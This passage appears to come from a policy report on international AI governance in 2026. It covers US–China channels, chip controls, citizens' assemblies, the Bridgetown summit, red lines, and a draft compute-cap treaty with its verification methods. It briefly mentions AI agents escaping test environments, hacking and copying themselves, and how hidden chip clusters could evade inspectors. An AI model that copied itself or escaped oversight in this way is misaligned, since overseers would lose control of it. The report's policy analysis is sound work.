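His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and warned that incidents like the hacking cases would become more serious as models improved. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wanted legal liability and regulation because the public suffers the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. Public opinion is closer to the critics. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in mid-September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development.

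The critics have the better case. OpenAI's halt shows that a company can restrain itself, but the companies that gave up their pledges to pause had also promised restraint in public. Self-policing works best when a company suffers most of the harm from its own mistakes, but an escaped agent mainly harms other people.

Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord and was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. The board's ability to check anything would depend on its access to the companies' models and its independence from their executives. Its independence is a fair concern because Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

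| Question | US–China incident channel | Reported military pledge | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Both governments | Both governments, by the American account | Six American companies |
| To do what? | Warn the other about serious incidents | Keep a human involved in major military actions | Set up internal controls, outside audits and a board committee |
| What triggers it? | A "serious" incident, with no public definition | A "major" action, with no public definition | Nothing; it applies from the start |
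| By when? | Promptly, with no fixed time | No date | No date |
| Who checks? | Nobody | Nobody | Auditors who work with the companies, and possibly a new board |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

### What China says it wants

Xi's remarks in Shenzhen about human control are part of a broader Chinese position. On 28 September, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said China wanted a fair system of global AI governance with the UN at its centre and was willing to keep talking to the United States, Xinhua reported. The American view is very different. Kratsios wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump again opposed global rules for AI on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

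China also objects to groups that leave it out. Shortly before Shenzhen, the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. Asked about it on 16 November, China's Foreign Ministry said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not form closed and exclusive circles, China News Service reported.

China's own proposal is a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang put forward in July 2025, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. Chinese officials have presented it as a way to share the benefits of AI with developing countries and bring national rules and technical standards closer together. Countries that cannot afford frontier AI have good reason to want those benefits shared. But the proposal is mainly about cooperation rather than the verification and emergency meetings that the September call asked for, and a Shanghai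 headquarters would make American membership unlikely.

Official Chinese writing on the dangers of AI has become much more direct. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The essay does not set policy, but officials read *Qiushi* for guidance on the party's thinking, so its publication there suggests that they can now raise the subject of loss of control.

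The same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. If those standards are binding and cover training as well as release, Chinese developers could face stricter national rules than American developers, who are covered by a voluntary accord and some state laws. The standards' effect on safety would also depend on what they measure, because a rule written mainly to control political content would do little to stop an AI agent from breaking out of a test environment.

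A government gives up little by making statements about human control. China could make its position more convincing by getting the Chinese companies that signed at Seoul to publish the safety frameworks they promised.

### Chip controls and the limits of trust

On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. These also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Renting had been a way around the older controls, because a company in Shenzhen could train a model on servers in another country without any chips entering China.

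AsiaOne reports that Nvidia's H200, its second-tier AI chip, remained the most advanced one that Chinese companies could buy with a licence. Bessent said they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own chips, and he guessed that China was many years behind. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the timing of the new restrictions did not stop the meeting, but that the leaders left the dispute unresolved. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the restrictions as a threat to the two countries' improved relations.

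The American government sees the controls partly as a safety measure. Bessent called a technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use for hacking. A longer lead might also let American developers slow down for testing without falling behind. But the administration is unlikely to use the lead that way, because it sees the lead as a reason not to add guardrails.

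The Chinese government has a different interest. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) judged after the May summit that Beijing was trying to gain time and prevent new tariffs and export controls. China can also apply pressure of its own. In 2025 it responded to US tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need. Because China is behind in AI and short of chips, it has reason to suspect that a proposed limit on AI is meant to keep it behind. The same suspicion could hinder the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects, because detailed test results show a rival how capable a model is.

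Chip controls may also make a future agreement harder to verify. Inspectors could count advanced chips more easily if a few American companies sold nearly all of them and knew their customers. As China builds its own supply, foreign governments will know less about how many chips it has and where they are.

These disputes affect even the modest arrangements both governments have accepted. Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce are still unsettled. China cut off military contacts over Taiwan in 2022, and it could cut off the AI channel too if the truce collapses. The governments could reduce that risk by giving the channel permanent staff outside the trade negotiations and agreeing in writing to keep it open during other disputes.

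## Democratic oversight: citizens' assemblies, parliaments and the Bridgetown summit

Two governments and a handful of companies largely decide how fast frontier AI advances, and most of the people it will affect have no part in those decisions. "Democratic oversight" can mean that elected governments and parliaments control the developers, that members of the public deliberate and give advice, or that every country gets a voice in international rules. Parliaments have the most power, but leaders can sign summit texts without consulting them. Citizens have deliberated on AI several times, often on questions that a company chose. At the Bridgetown summit in November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework within a year.

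These remedies can conflict. American voters elected a president who rejects international rules for AI, so respecting their choice leads to a different result than giving every country a voice. A majority at the UN also includes many governments that were not freely elected.

### What parliaments can do

A parliament can pass binding laws, withhold money and summon executives to testify. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both came from elected legislatures. But *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to a stalled bill in London, a slimmed-down act in Brussels and shelved disclosure rules in Washington. It argues that the side that turned up organised at every stage was not the public.

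Parliaments have even less control over summit commitments. The United States has partly remedied this by requiring the State Department, since September 2023, to send Congress the texts of significant non-binding agreements. British governments must put treaties before Parliament but have no such duty for political commitments. Members who received a list of promises could at least ask a minister each year which ones the government had kept.

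A parliament's reach usually ends at the border, though, so Finnish members cannot make an American company slow down.

### How a citizens' assembly on AI would work

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, wants ordinary people to help make decisions about AI directly. In *Fortune*, she called for global public deliberation on AI (Landemore, 2023). According to Democracy Without Borders, she and the philosopher John Tasioulas also suggested replacing OpenAI's appointed board members with a worldwide citizens' assembly, or adding such an assembly to the board.

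In September 2026, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, applied the idea to the AI race in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. They compare the race to a "stag hunt", a situation from game theory in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each would rather share the stag than catch a hare alone, but goes after the hare if he expects the others to leave.

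Whether this comparison holds depends on how much a country values a lead over a rival that has slowed down. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it values a shared slowdown at 4, a race between the two at 2, and slowing down alone at 0. If the lead is worth 3, the country should slow down as long as it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Inspections could raise its confidence to that level. If the lead is worth 5, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so assurances about the rival would not change the decision.

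Landemore and Tang believe the real race is of the first kind, because a temporary lead might end in ruin for everyone, including the leader. President Trump's explanation for avoiding guardrails, "because we're leading", suggests that he values the lead more highly than they do. If so, an assembly would first have to change governments' view of the danger.

If the stag hunt is the right model, each side needs a way to verify what the other is doing and a witness that both believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. But Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators whom the companies engage and who apply the companies' own thresholds cannot reassure a rival government. They therefore want an assembly independent of both the laboratories and national governments.

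The organisers would first have to draw the members by lot, which is difficult because there is no list of everyone in the world. In 2021, the organisers of a global assembly on climate change instead picked 100 places at random, giving populous areas a higher chance, and local groups recruited several candidates in each. A second lottery then chose 100 people who roughly matched the world's population by age, gender and education. A group of that size would include about 17 or 18 people from India and as many from China.

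Next, the members have to learn enough to decide. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* describes the usual method, in which members hear from experts and people with a stake in the matter, then discuss the choices with facilitators. On AI, they might question an evaluator, a company executive, and officials from Washington and Beijing. Small groups with interpreters would then draft recommendations, and the whole assembly would vote on them. Requiring 75 of 100 members to agree would prevent a narrow majority from speaking for the world.

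The recommendations also have to reach someone who can act on them. In August 2026, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposed three stages:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI, and produce a first draft of shared principles within months.
2. People from many countries discuss and correct the draft online, with AI systems as facilitators.
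3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, feed into a global assembly that can ratify, amend or replace the text. The UN would convene it.

The final text would have no legal force. Landemore expects it to gain influence slowly, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did, and wants countries that refuse to take part to lose access to joint safety research and favourable chip supplies. That threat would work on countries that rely on others for chips, but it would barely affect the United States, whose companies design most of them.

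### What happened when citizens deliberated

By November 2021, the OECD had counted almost 600 citizens' assemblies on subjects from abortion to city planning, according to DemocracyNext's *AI governance*. AI companies organized some of the largest exercises on technology. In 2022, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality.

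In October 2023, Meta held a forum on generative AI with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The forum was a deliberative poll, in which organisers survey a representative sample, give participants balanced information, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. Majorities in each country accepted chatbots behaving like humans or drawing on earlier conversations, provided that users knew about it. A yes-or-no poll would not have revealed that condition. However, Meta chose the subject and was free to ignore the results.

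Anthropic went further in one respect by training a model on what people said. In 2023, it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to ask roughly 1,000 Americans for principles that an AI system should follow. They proposed and voted on statements online but did not discuss them with one another. In some areas, the resulting model was less biased than one trained on the company's own principles. But the trial did not give the public a lasting role. As Landemore points out, a small internal team, helped by Claude and a few outside experts, wrote the new constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026.

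Governments have also set such advice aside. In 2019 and 2020, 150 French citizens spent nine months preparing 149 climate proposals, which President Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". The government weakened or rejected many of them, and the citizens later rated its response 3.3 out of 10. Ireland's assembly on abortion had a clearer route to a decision. A parliamentary committee examined its recommendations, the government called a referendum, and in May 2018 about two thirds of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban.

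In Canada, citizens' assemblies on online expression recommended a digital regulator, an ombudsperson and more openness about how algorithms make decisions, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. A government bill of February 2024 would have created similar bodies, but it died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

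The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues more broadly that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on random selection and deliberation, and should pay more attention to lasting publics. The lack of a lasting public is a serious problem for a temporary assembly, whose members go home when it ends. An assembly probably needs allies such as trade unions or political parties, which can return the next year to ask why nothing has happened.

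### Measuring "strong public buy-in"

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. The signatories would lift it only once there was both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers could build such systems safely and controllably. Stuart Russell, who supports the statement, said it was "not a ban in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures, according to Storyboard18's *Prince Harry, Meghan join global call to ban ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

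The proposal would also keep the prohibition in place if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe but the public still did not want it. People might accept that a machine is controllable but still object to its owners' power or to losing their own jobs.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 repeats both conditions (text on *Say No To Reckless AI*). Its supporters include American trade unions, evangelical leaders, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 83% of Americans polled agreed that "Humanity must remain in control of AI".

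That sentence is hard to disagree with, so the result is weak evidence of what people would give up to keep control. The Future of Life Institute got better evidence by asking 2,000 American adults a more specific question in autumn 2025. In that poll, 64% wanted developers to wait until superintelligence was proven safe, or never to build it, and only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The institute organised the campaign, which is a reason to look for other polls. In an independent Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, a smaller majority, 55%, favoured slowing AI down.

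All three polls covered only Americans. In *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) notes that polls give only a broad idea of what the public would think of different proposals. Petitions are an even weaker measure of buy-in. The campaign group Ekō hopes to build the largest public campaign on AI in history with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), but a petition counts only the people who agree with it.

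A usable test would have to specify whose consent counts and how much is enough. Suppose five regions of equal population hold deliberative polls on whether to allow a particular system, and support is 70%, 66%, 62%, 58% and 44%. The average is 60%, which sounds like strong buy-in, yet most people in one region object. Switzerland addresses this problem in constitutional referendums by requiring a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. A similar rule for AI could require 60% support overall and more than half in every region.

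That rule would make approval very difficult, which many signatories would welcome, but it would also let a minority of the world's people block a technology that might cure diseases for the rest. The phrase "strong public buy-in" lets drafters avoid the necessary choice between those dangers.

### What small states asked for in Bridgetown

On 23 November 2026, Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. According to Global Issues, the US government planned to send a senior diplomat, the organisers expected experts from China, and military uses of AI were off the agenda. The organisers wanted to close a gap in countries' ability to cope with AI risks. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six.

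According to a UN News report on allAfrica (2026), Guterres said that AI was moving power from states to "a small number of companies and persons". He also said that 111 of the countries at the Global Dialogue in July had never taken part in a discussion on AI before.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, made two demands that are more concrete than most of what larger countries have signed. If a company's AI agent hacks a bank in Barbados, she wants the company to pay. She also wants her government to have a "kill switch" that cuts off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said it "has to be a condition of the sale."

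Barbados could write the switch into its own contracts. The switch would stop a faulty model in a Barbadian ministry but not an agent attacking from a server abroad. Using it could also disrupt a hospital that depended on the model, so the government would need a backup system. Compensation is harder to secure, because a court in Bridgetown may struggle to collect money from a company in San Francisco. Barbados could instead require sellers to carry insurance that pays out locally.

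However, Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so an AI company can afford to lose its market. Small countries would have more influence if they set the same conditions together. Macron offered a possible route in a video message to the summit, arguing that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to get access to markets. He said 18 heads of state and government had now signed it, twice the number of countries on the Dutch list two weeks earlier.

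The summit's text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, so that every country has a basic level of computing power.

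Suppose ten countries jointly buy 500 GPUs at $40,000 per GPU. The total is $20 million, or $2 million per country, before electricity, buildings and staff. If each country bought 50 GPUs separately, the total would be the same, but no country could run a job that needs 400 at once. By sharing, each country could use all 500 for about five weeks a year. Caribbean governments already share risk in a similar way through a disaster insurance fund they set up in 2007.

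With such a pool, researchers could adapt open-weight models to Caribbean creoles and test whether the models' safeguards work in those languages. The UN's scientific panel has found that models perform much worse, and can be less safe, in many smaller languages. But the pool could not train a rival to the leading models, because that takes many thousands of chips. It would also help little in testing closed models, which requires the developer's permission. The countries would have to agree that the one hosting the chips could not cut off the others' access.

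### Guterres's one-year deadline

Guterres wants UN members to agree on a framework that covers shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation, and support for countries that cannot afford them. Countries would use the framework as a basis for their own safety systems. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said it would not be a treaty or regulation.

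That could be very useful to a government with three officials working on AI, who would not have to write everything from scratch. It would do less to restrain a developer in a country that ignored it.

The request has a deadline of November 2027, while most summit texts have none. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to press governments to meet it. UN members took eleven months, from September 2024 to August 2025, just to settle the terms of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, and how to test frontier models is a more contentious question. Members can start without American consent, because no country has a veto in the General Assembly, and they could use the Dialogue in May 2027 to review a first draft.

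### Slowness, expertise, secrecy and governments that are not democratic

OpenAI released Astra four weeks after it began to suspect the model was dangerous, while France's climate convention took nine months. An assembly that had to approve each model would either delay every release or decide too late. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies instead decide what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and leave urgent technical incidents to others. Citizens could decide in advance that no company may release a model above a certain level of risk, and a testing institute could apply that rule within days.

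AI can also speed up consultation. In 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. However, the respondents were the company's own customers, and an AI model's summary may distort what people say. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that answers from 25 leading models often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person in the 88 countries covered by a global survey. If a company's model summarises the public's views on that company, someone independent should check a sample of the original answers.

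Few members of a citizens' assembly would be AI specialists, but few members of parliament are either, and juries decide murder cases on forensic evidence they could not have produced themselves. The harder problem is choosing who informs the assembly. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes an American council of 100 people with two-year terms and three months of training, using materials compiled by experts in government and industry. A council trained by the industry it judges would have trouble winning trust. Companies and their critics could each choose some of the experts, and the organisers could publish everything the members receive.

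Secrecy is harder to deal with. Nobody should show working attack code to 100 members of the public, and a company can reasonably refuse to reveal how it trains its models. Assembly members can still judge whether a risk is acceptable from a summary, such as a finding that a model can break into most hospital networks without help, but they have to trust whoever wrote it. Parliaments partly solve this problem with committees that may read secret material. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, for example, examines the spy agencies and publishes reports with sensitive passages removed. A similar committee could check whether the assembly's summary was fair.

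China poses the most serious problem for a global assembly. Its government could block recruitment or pressure members, and a Chinese citizen who criticised official policy might be punished at home. Secret ballots and anonymous participation would reduce the danger but not remove it. Organisers could also publish results by region to show whether Chinese members voted with suspicious unanimity. Leaving China out would be safer for participants, but then Beijing would have no reason to accept the assembly as a neutral witness, which was the purpose of Landemore and Tang's proposal. Until organisers solve that problem, an assembly drawn from willing countries is more realistic.

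### A clause that obliges governments to answer

Such an assembly could start without new powers if the signatories had to respond to it in public. An invented clause combines it with reports to parliament:

> Each government will send this text to its parliament within 30 days of signing, with a list of its promises and their deadlines. A minister will report on them in public every year. The signatories will fund an assembly of 200 people, drawn by lot from their countries, which will meet for four months each year to advise on one question about acceptable risk. An independent panel will run the lottery and choose experts from lists that companies and their critics propose. Each signatory government and company will reply to every recommendation within 90 days and give reasons for any it rejects. Governments will not give new AI contracts to a company that has not replied.

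| Question | Bridgetown Call to Action | Guterres's framework | Model clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Nobody; it urges governments, companies and funders to act | Nobody yet; countries would choose how to use it | Signatory governments and companies |
| To do what? | Invest in AI capacity in the Global South | Agree on common safety measures and testing | Report to parliament, fund an assembly, answer its advice |
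| What triggers it? | Nothing | Nothing | Signing the text; each recommendation |
| By when? | No date | November 2027 | 30 days to inform parliament, 90 days to reply |
| Who checks? | Nobody | Independent oversight, still to be designed | Parliaments and the assembly |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing | Nothing | Questions in parliament; no new contracts for silent companies |

The cost would be modest. If an international assembly cost €20 million a year, mostly for travel, interpreters and staff, the 32 states that back the September call would each pay €625,000 a year.

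A company could reject every recommendation and keep its contracts, as long as it gave reasons. This weakens the clause but makes it easier to sign, and published reasons would give parliaments something specific to challenge. In a signatory country whose parliament never questions its government, the reporting duty would achieve little, and the assembly's published advice might be the only independent judgement citizens could read.

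## Binding limits on development: red lines, draft treaties and pacing

Governments have promised to test advanced AI, share information about it and warn each other of accidents, but they have not agreed to limit how capable a system a company or country may build. Three proposals from outside the summits go further. The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks governments to ban certain uses and behaviours by the end of 2026. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, have drafted a treaty that caps the computing power used to train a model. Employees of AI companies, and later Dario Amodei of Anthropic, want ways to slow development without stopping it.

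### What a red line forbids

According to the OECD, more than 200 prominent people and over 50 organisations backed the red lines call, which launched on 22 September 2025. The campaign's website, *red lines*, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear and verifiable prohibitions "with robust enforcement mechanisms". The backers also wanted an independent organisation to put the agreement into effect, according to the encyclopedia article *Global call for AI red lines*. By early December 2026, governments had reached no such agreement.

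The signatories did not settle what to ban. Their suggestions include prohibiting some uses of AI, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons or using it to score citizens on their social behaviour. They also include actions an AI system must never take even if a person asks, such as copying itself onto other computers without permission.

A red line is stricter than a capability threshold. When OpenAI's Astra reached the company's Critical threshold for hacking, OpenAI added safeguards and then released the model. A red line against releasing any model with that ability would have blocked the release, however good the safeguards were.

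Bans on uses of AI are easier to write than bans on model behaviour because they apply to people, whom a court can punish. The EU already prohibits some kinds of social scoring, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bans on behaviour require a guarantee that no developer can currently give, since a model that never copies itself in a thousand tests might still do so on the next run.

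A government could instead forbid developers from connecting a model to the internet until two institutes have tried and failed to make it copy itself. This threshold with a strict consequence may be close to what the campaign wants, since it asks on its website for "shared thresholds" that build on companies' voluntary commitments. Leaving the list open probably helped the campaign attract signatures, but it also left governments to negotiate every prohibition from the beginning.

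### A treaty that counts computing power

The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is much more specific. It includes figures, procedures and a commentary on most articles. A predecessor, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties when few people had written down concrete terms.

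The draft treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence until people know how to do so safely, which could take decades. The researchers define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that ability or reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so the draft limits the computation used in training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, also relies on limits on training computation, because the science of proving a system safe was too undeveloped to build an agreement on.

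The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports its code, data and plans in advance, and uses only approved methods; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
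| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are low enough that nobody could repeat the training run of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and was close to the frontier in 2025. The researchers wanted a margin for error because they do not know where the danger begins. Treaties have set limits below existing levels before, as when the naval powers agreed in 1922 to scrap dozens of large warships. The draft also allows exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

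Counting operations is possible because large training runs need specialised chips. The draft counts these chips in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia chip. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility open to inspectors. Governments would register all such clusters within 120 days of the treaty taking effect and update the register at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and wait for approval. Owners could keep their chips, though some would have to house them in a larger data centre and use them remotely.

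An executive council would oversee all this. Its first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections. The head of that body could tighten the computing limits immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Enforcement would start with diplomatic pressure and sanctions. Countries outside the treaty would generally be unable to buy AI chips from members. If a government still pursued superintelligence, members could escalate to other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. According to the commentary, chips are easier to disable when they are kept in a few known places.

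That threat is credible against a small country but much less so against the two that run the council, because disabling a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war. Either of the two could also block an inspection of its own territory, since the article on the council, as written, requires consensus to approve challenge inspections, which are inspections of suspicious sites. The other would then have to rely on its spies.

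### Sixteen chips and a shrinking limit

The figure of 16 chips follows from the training limits. Under realistic but favourable conditions, one H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 16 perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶. At that rate they need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts, and two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. A small undeclared cluster could therefore cross the monitoring threshold easily, but most developers would not wait long enough to reach the banned level.

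A larger hidden cluster is more worrying. At the same speed, 100 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months and 1,000 chips in 12 days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres of 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A cheat with a few hundred chips might therefore break the ban before being found. The low limit provides some protection, because the resulting model would still be weaker than the best of 2025. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

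That protection weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. The table applies that rate to the 10²⁴ limit.

| Years after the limit is set | What a 10²⁴ run achieves, in FLOP at the original efficiency | Limit needed to hold ability constant | Time for 16 H100s to reach that limit |
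|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

The draft is a year old, and if the trend has continued since then, a developer could now match DeepSeek-V3 without exceeding the limit. After a little over four years, the ban would have to start at 10²² FLOP, where the draft now only begins monitoring, to stay as strict. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, that would take about two and a half years. A single invention can also cause a sudden jump in efficiency. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

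The council could keep lowering the limit, but inspectors would then have to find ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. The researchers consider that impractical and unacceptable, so their draft aims to slow technical progress by restricting research into more efficient training of general-purpose models, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal. The researchers say a research ban is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative.

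Another of the draft's assumptions has become harder to defend. The draft focuses on training because, in August 2025, running existing models did not clearly bring superintelligence much closer. The researchers warned that once a model could automate a large part of AI development, governments would also have to control how people used it, which requires more intrusive monitoring. By July 2026, leading companies believed they could be close to building such a model.

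### What inspectors could detect

Governments could check a computing limit in several ways, and these differ greatly in what they reveal and how soon they could work.

| Method | What it can detect | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Counting new chips | Chips that leave a factory and never reach a declared site | Feasible soon, because few companies make the key parts; older chips and China's own production are harder to track |
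| Satellite images and power use | Large undeclared data centres, probably down to about 10,000 H100s | Available now |
| Declarations and inspections | Chips missing from a declared site, or present without explanation | Familiar from arms control, but needs trained staff and legal access |
| Monitoring inside data centres | Whether chips are training a new model or running an old one | Partly ready; inspectors would have to stay on site |
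| Security features on the chip | What the chip is doing, without an inspector present | Two to five years of development, then time to replace or adapt existing chips |
| Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence | Secret projects and banned research | Available now, but no one can count on a source coming forward |

Monitoring inside a data centre can use physical differences between tasks. With 2025 methods, chips had to exchange far more data during training than while answering users. Inspectors could therefore require slower cables between chips, which would let a company run its chatbot but not train a new one. They could also rerun a sample of the operator's declared jobs and compare the results.

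For banned research, the inspectors would watch people more than machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. American and Chinese officials could interview them, track their job changes and place auditors in high-risk organisations. A centre founded in 1994 offers a gentler precedent: it kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work so that they would not sell their knowledge.

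No single verification method is enough. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Harack and colleagues identify more than 20 mechanisms and group them into six layers, each meant to cover every step of the check. They point out that a system is only as robust as its weakest step. Perfect monitoring of declared chips would still miss an undeclared site, and testing a company's public chatbot provides no information about a model it has not released.

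Optimists and sceptics disagree mainly about that weakest step. The law professors Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. The sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that governments can constrain AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Their case is good for the largest data centres but much weaker for a few hundred chips in an ordinary building, and this weakness matters more each year as efficiency improves.

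Governments have dealt with such a gap before by leaving out of a treaty what they could not check. The 1963 nuclear test ban allowed underground explosions because they were too hard to detect. An AI agreement could likewise begin with the biggest sites. In one version that Scher and colleagues suggest, countries would declare data centres with more than 100,000 chips in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. But this delay would give countries time to move anything they wanted to hide.

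### Who would hold the power, and what people would lose

A government that knows where every large cluster is and who works on AI could use that knowledge against its critics. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty creates this risk but argue that the present course is worse, because a company that managed to control a superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people with unrivalled power. They suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and controls shared between countries as safeguards.

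Their comparison is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon. Anyone who thinks it is far off will see a treaty that creates new surveillance powers now to prevent a concentration of power that may never happen. The safeguards would also have to work in China, where courts and journalists cannot restrain the government. Other countries would have little say, since the two council members could veto any change.

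The other main drawback is losing what AI might have achieved in the meantime. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. The draft would let people keep using existing models and would encourage specialised medical AI. But if a cure depended on a more capable general model, patients would have to wait, perhaps for decades.

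Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the loss. Their argument is hard to dispute if that estimate is right, but experts disagree about the estimate. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, so most put it lower. Scher and colleagues also admit that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

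### Slowing down without stopping

Pacing means slowing the development of more capable AI so that safety work can keep up. A pause would halt that development for a time.

The idea gained wide attention on 28 July 2026, when 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a joint letter, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The signatories later numbered 1,171 and included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, while competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. It asked the US government to back international work on the technical methods and rules that would make it possible to deliberately slow automated AI development. The letter did not ask for a slowdown itself,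 which made it easier for people with different views of the danger to sign.

Amodei asked for an actual slowdown that September. On 30 November, he outlined a US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that helps build better AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The government could also block training or a release, according to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should mostly remain free to go further and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued.

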